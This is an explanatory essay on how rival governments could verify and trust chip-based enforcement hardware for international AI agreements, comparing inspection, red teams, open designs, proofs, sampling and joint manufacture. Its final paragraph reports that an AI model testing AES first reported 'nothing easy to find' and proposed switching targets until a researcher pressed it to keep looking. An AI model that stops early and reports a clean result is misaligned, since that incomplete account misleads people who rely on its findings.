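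Since 2025, researchers have published detailed proposals for checking whether countries obey agreements on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven would send inspectors to data centers, four include checks built into the chips, and four include a kill switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining chip features with attached monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying, so that if a country evaded one method, another might still catch it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

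Hardware can contribute to such a system only if the parties trust it. They could try to establish that trust in five ways:

| Route | Whom it could convince | What it leaves unproved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified assessment by one government | Its own officials, perhaps close allies | Whether that government is keeping a flaw for its own use | Low; the laboratories exist |
| Cleared outsiders with a published verdict | Much of the public at home; some buyers | Anything outside the panel's assignment; later versions | Experts' time; access to trade secrets |
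| Red teams chosen by each rival | Each rival, mainly about hidden switches | Flaws that a team missed or kept to itself | Giving a rival samples and drawings |
| Open design with secret keys | Anyone with the expertise | Whether the chip matches the design; who controls the keys | A new design; possibly slower chips |
| Joint design and manufacture | The governments that take part | Later tampering; collusion against other countries | Years of work and permanent supervision |

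### Classified assessment by one government

This route follows the Energy Department's treatment of PALs. A government laboratory would receive the chip's full design, try to defeat the chip, and report in secret to the officials who rely on it.

Government testing would probably improve on current practice. Academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their hardware. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it counted in 2024, and Nvidia said it had no program to reward outsiders for finding flaws. Government testers may also know things that commercial testers don't. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions rumors of American government projects with better physical defenses than any product on sale.

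A secret assessment may be enough for a domestic rule. Petrie and Aarne think even limited security could suffice there, because a company would struggle to hide from its own government a major effort to break the hardware.

Foreign buyers, however, may see the assessor as an adversary. A government that finds a flaw in chips its rivals use could tell the manufacturer, or it could keep the flaw secret for its spies to exploit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and a method of generating random numbers.

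The suspicion that the NSA had sabotaged the DES cipher was partly wrong. The cipher's key was too short, but around 1990 cryptographers learned that its internal tables, which the agency had influenced, protected it against a powerful attack. Until then, outsiders had been unable to tell for about 15 years whether the agency had strengthened the cipher or weakened it. A secret report on an AI chip would leave foreign buyers in the same position.

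### Cleared outsiders with a published verdict

A panel could reassure more people if its members did not work for the government or the manufacturer and could publish their conclusions. The Skipjack panel's verdict on the cipher held up, and British ministers believed the Huawei center's criticism, so this approach has a reasonable record. Both cases suggest that the panel would need to examine the whole system, including the update keys, and check that the firmware it reads is the firmware on the chips. It would also have to repeat its review whenever the firmware or the chips changed.

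Besides describing its tests, the panel could report whether anyone can stop the chip remotely and how many people must approve an update. These facts would answer many of a buyer's questions without helping an attacker.

A flaw that nobody can repair would be harder to handle. Manufacturers can update much of a chip's firmware, but they usually cannot change its circuits after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Panelists who found such a flaw would face strong pressure to call it minor. Publishing it might also tell every owner that evasion was possible, years before replacement chips arrived. Governments should therefore settle in advance who decides on publication and how long a manufacturer may delay it.

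Even an honest panel would do little to reassure a rival government if the panelists held American security clearances. China could reasonably ask to choose some of them, and the United States would then have to decide whether to show Chinese experts the design.

### Red teams chosen by each rival

Each government could also send its own attackers to test the hardware. Baker and colleagues propose testing by intelligence agencies or through an international contest, after pilot programs but before mass production, while repairs are still affordable. Aarne and Petrie would also let security researchers obtain randomly selected devices and reward authorized teams for corrupting the production process.

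The attackers should expect to find a weakness. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever the security community got hold of a hardware security module, a device built specifically to protect keys, it broke the module's protection. That is one expert's impression, but it makes an early report that an AI chip has no weaknesses hard to believe.

The advantage of this route is that each government already trusts its own team. A failed attack still shows only that this team found no way in, but the government knows who was on it and how hard they tried.

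A rival red team may not report what it finds. If Chinese testers found a switch that let the United States disable Chinese chips, China would have good reason to complain, but if they found a way to evade the agreed limits, China might keep it secret. A rival team's report that it found no problems is therefore more credible about hidden switches than about evasion.

Harack and colleagues suggest paying large public rewards to the first person who reports each flaw. The money would not tempt an intelligence agency, but the agency would have less reason to keep a flaw secret if an outsider might soon report it. The rewards would work best if many people could study the device.

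Nvidia would object to giving a rival country its chip designs. Baker and colleagues argue that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips, so disclosure may do less harm than Nvidia would fear. That probably wouldn't persuade a company, since a thief may have only part of a design or an old version. A better answer is to put the enforcement functions in a separate, simpler device and show the rival only that device.

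### Open design with secret keys

The flexHEG proposal takes this route. Anyone could read the design of its guarantee processor, and only the cryptographic keys would be secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it could be much simpler than the chip it monitors. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years and that the whole development program would cost $10 million to $100 million. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more, at $120 billion, but the development estimate doesn't include manufacturing and installing the new devices.

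Designers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, two existing open designs for security hardware. But a reviewed component protects nothing if the rest of the system can bypass it, and Baker and colleagues warn that the open part of a chip could be a decoy. Reviewers therefore also have to examine the component's connections to the AI chip.

The design of the physical protection is the hardest part to publish. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard, but little public information about how they resist tampering. Their makers probably rely partly on secrecy, because attackers have a greater advantage in hardware than in cryptography. But Aarne and Petrie favor openness about how factories are supervised, since the main potential attackers are the participating governments, which would know the arrangements anyway. The same argument applies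 to an enclosure those governments design together, though it is weaker for a commercial device whose likely attackers are smugglers.

Openness also doesn't settle who holds the signing keys. If one company can sign updates alone, it can replace the program everyone reviewed with one nobody else has seen. The device could require signatures from several governments, but then any of them could block an urgent repair.

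Baker and colleagues describe a compromise for chips that need renewable licenses. The host country would issue licenses to its own chips from a small number of known machines, and the inspecting country would monitor those machines' communications. The inspectors would see how many licenses the host issued but could not refuse one. This would remove the most obvious kill switch, although the host would need protected backup machines in case somebody sabotaged the originals.

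### What a formal proof adds

Reviewers of an open design can still overlook a mistake. Testing helps, but a single 64-bit input to a circuit has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testers can try only a tiny share of them.

A formal proof covers every possible case. Engineers describe the circuit mathematically, state exactly what it must do, for example "never install an update without three valid signatures," and prove that the circuit as described always complies. A rival government can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it, as with the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro would require for programs. No other evidence about a device is as easy for a suspicious government to verify for itself.

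Proofs are most practical for small, narrow designs. Baker and colleagues point out that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and has had more than a thousand security flaws in recent years, while programs of tens of thousands of lines could provide the isolation needed here. They also cite seL4, an operating system whose developers published a proof of its correctness in 2009. Such proofs have taken a great deal of labor, which better AI should reduce.

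Even a correct proof about signatures does not show that the device keeps its owner's data private, or rule out physical interference that makes a circuit behave differently from its model. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defenses much less suitable for this kind of proof than software or logic.

Most importantly, the proof covers only the design, not the manufactured chip. A manufacturer could publish a correct design with a valid proof and then build something else.

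### Destroying some chips to check the rest

Inspectors can look for such a substitution by taking chips apart. They remove one layer at a time, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the approved design. This destroys the chip, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect the most advanced chips like this without damaging them, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors therefore take apart a random sample and use the results to draw conclusions about the remaining chips.

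Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and inspectors destroy 300. Each chip has a 0.3 percent chance of selection, so an altered chip escapes with a probability of 0.997. If *K* chips are altered, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is approximately

1 − 0.997^*K*

The chance is about 95 percent if 1,000 chips, or 1 percent of the fleet, have been altered, but only about 3 percent if ten have.

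| Altered chips in a fleet of 100,000 | Inspect 300 | Inspect 300, recognizing half the alterations | Inspect 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 0.15 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 | 3 percent | 1.5 percent | 26 percent |
| 100 | 26 percent | 14 percent | 95 percent |
| 1,000 | 95 percent | 78 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

Inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips. At $30,000 each, that would cost almost $800 million, compared with $9 million for the original 300. A separate enforcement device would be much cheaper than an AI chip, so a factory could make thousands of extras for inspectors to destroy.

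How much ten altered chips matter depends on the cheat's goal. Training a leading model secretly takes thousands of chips, and a kill switch in ten chips would do a buyer little harm, so a sample of 300 is useful against both threats. For spying, however, Harack and colleagues warn that one altered chip might be enough to reach sensitive data inside a protected group of chips, and sampling cannot realistically rule out a single altered chip.

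Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one device in a thousand. They calculate that this would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. For ten altered devices, the same formula gives about 1 percent. A dishonest factory could make such a batch with a second set of masks, the stencils that print a chip's circuits. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), this would likely escape standard tests, but masks are expensive, so a factory would do it only for a large reward.

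All these figures except those in the third column assume that inspectors recognize an altered chip when they examine it. Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this assumption on four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometers, according to an abstract from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (2022). One team made small changes to the layouts, and another tried to find them by comparing microscope images of the chips with the designs. The results were encouraging, but the searchers missed some changes on the chips with the smallest features, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The most advanced AI chips have much smaller features than any of the four tested.

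If inspectors recognize an altered chip only half the time they examine one, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips falls from 95 to 78 percent. If their method can never detect a particular alteration, destroying more chips won't help them find it.

Speed is a lesser problem, because laboratories can examine different layers on different copies of the chip at the same time. But even if the sample is clean, the owner could later alter the remaining chips, so inspectors would need seals, cameras and repeat visits.

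### Joint design and manufacture

Rival governments could make an altered batch less likely by designing and producing the hardware together. Aarne and Petrie recommend that each side justify every design choice to the other, since a secret weakness is harder to add when someone questions the purpose of each part. Representatives of each side would be present at the factory, machines would produce only the approved design, and finished devices would be randomly assigned to different testing sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also propose inspectors, cameras and employee interviews at chip factories.

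This route could give the participating governments more confidence than any other, because each would have taken part in every stage. Countries outside the arrangement would have to trust that the participants had not conspired against them.

The companies might refuse. Harack and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Nvidia depend on trade secrets that joint supervision could expose, and that their governments would treat the exposure as an economic and perhaps a military threat. Older manufacturing methods would reveal less and produce chips that are easier to inspect but slower. The lower speed may be acceptable for a separate enforcement device, though not for the AI chip itself.

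If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own version of the enforcement processor. The device would run both and continue only if they agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra parts might raise the cost of enforcement from 5 percent of the hardware's cost to 10 percent. Neither side could secretly permit a violation, but either could block even authorized use of the chips by making its processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie also consider using three processors and following the majority, which works if the third supplier isn't secretly helping one of the other two.

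The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* argues that decades of arms-control talks never produced a chip design that both the United States and Russia would trust. But Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet technical teams did develop and test nuclear verification equipment together. The post's objection is still serious, because information barriers, though far simpler than an AI chip, reached only demonstrations and exercises.

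Joint production may also come too late. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in enforcement would displace other chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concedes that the proposal could be excessive or too slow, but argues that even a few prototypes would be valuable, for example to let rival governments verify tests of each other's AI models.

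### Avoiding the need for a trusted chip

Some researchers think it is better to require less trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary.

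The proposed device would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without computing, would let the host see every bit sent to the inspector. Later, the inspector could choose some hashes at random and require the host to supply the matching data to a protected facility for checking. The device would also remove places in the traffic where a message could be hidden, an idea that goes back partly to work Gustavus Simmons published in 1984.

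Checking records this way destroys nothing, so inspectors can check much larger samples. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would give a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

This approach requires less examination of chips but more guards. Inspectors would have to make sure that the data center had no other cable, radio or removable disk. The device is meant to keep the host from getting the results of forbidden computing out of the building unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the computing itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes a similar trade, relying on guards and site inspections instead of close examination of chips.

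A still simpler option is to turn the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require this wherever inspectors could not otherwise be confident about what the chips were doing. An inspector can confirm that a building has no power without understanding how the chips work. But chips that are off do nothing useful, which gives their owners a strong reason to support better verification.

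Trusted chips and guarded buildings don't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

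### How long a verdict lasts

Any of these routes might lead people to judge the hardware trustworthy, but AI can now find flaws that experts have missed for years. The clearest recent example is a flaw in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures that was competing to become an American standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. Its designers had published it so that anyone could try to break it, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

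Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one researcher who was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but doubling the keys to restore their strength would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

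Enforcement hardware needs digital signatures to authenticate its reports and updates, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that resist quantum computers. Suppose engineers had built HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist them, permanently into a chip and formally proved that the chip rejected unsigned updates. After July 2026, the proof would still have been correct, but it would have relied on the mistaken assumption that forging a signature was as hard as HAWK's designers believed.

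Publishing HAWK's design gave the attacker everything it needed, but it also meant that somebody found the flaw before anyone depended on HAWK. The designers received the attack in June, before the public did. If the design had been secret, only the owner's testers and successful spies could have looked for flaws. The owner of a secret design can run the same AI models in private, and $100,000 is little for a government. A thief with the drawings can do the same and has no reason to announce the result. AI therefore makes it riskier to depend on a secret design, because a single leak could quickly lead to a working attack.

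HAWK was relatively new, so its case doesn't show that every verdict now expires in two years. Anthropic also used the model against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and improved an attack on a version with seven of its ten rounds. The full cipher, which experts have studied for more than 20 years, was unaffected. This is a reason to build enforcement hardware from old, heavily studied parts where possible, and it counts somewhat against new designs that suspicious governments might want to create together.

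HAWK's flaw was also mathematical, so an AI model could search for it without touching any equipment, whereas attacking a chip's enclosure requires samples, instruments and skilled people. Firmware is more exposed than the enclosure because it is software, and Anthropic says the same model found exploitable flaws in almost every program it examined. It would therefore be sensible to test the firmware whenever a much stronger AI model appeared, and the physical defenses less often. A hundred searches at the price of the HAWK search would cost $10 million, about as much as 330 H100 chips.

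Checking a claimed flaw can take longer than finding it. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A review body could receive far more claims than it could check, and a rival might submit false ones to discredit the hardware. Anthropic found the attack on HAWK much easier to confirm because it could run from start to finish and recover a key. Reviewers of enforcement hardware could give priority to attacks that someone can demonstrate on a sample device.

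A clean result from an AI model can also mean that the model gave up too early. In its first runs against AES, Claude reported "nothing easy to find" and suggested changing the target. It found the better attack after a researcher told it several times to keep looking for new ideas. Anyone who publishes a clean AI test of a chip should therefore record which model they used, how long it ran and what its operators did when it tried to stop.
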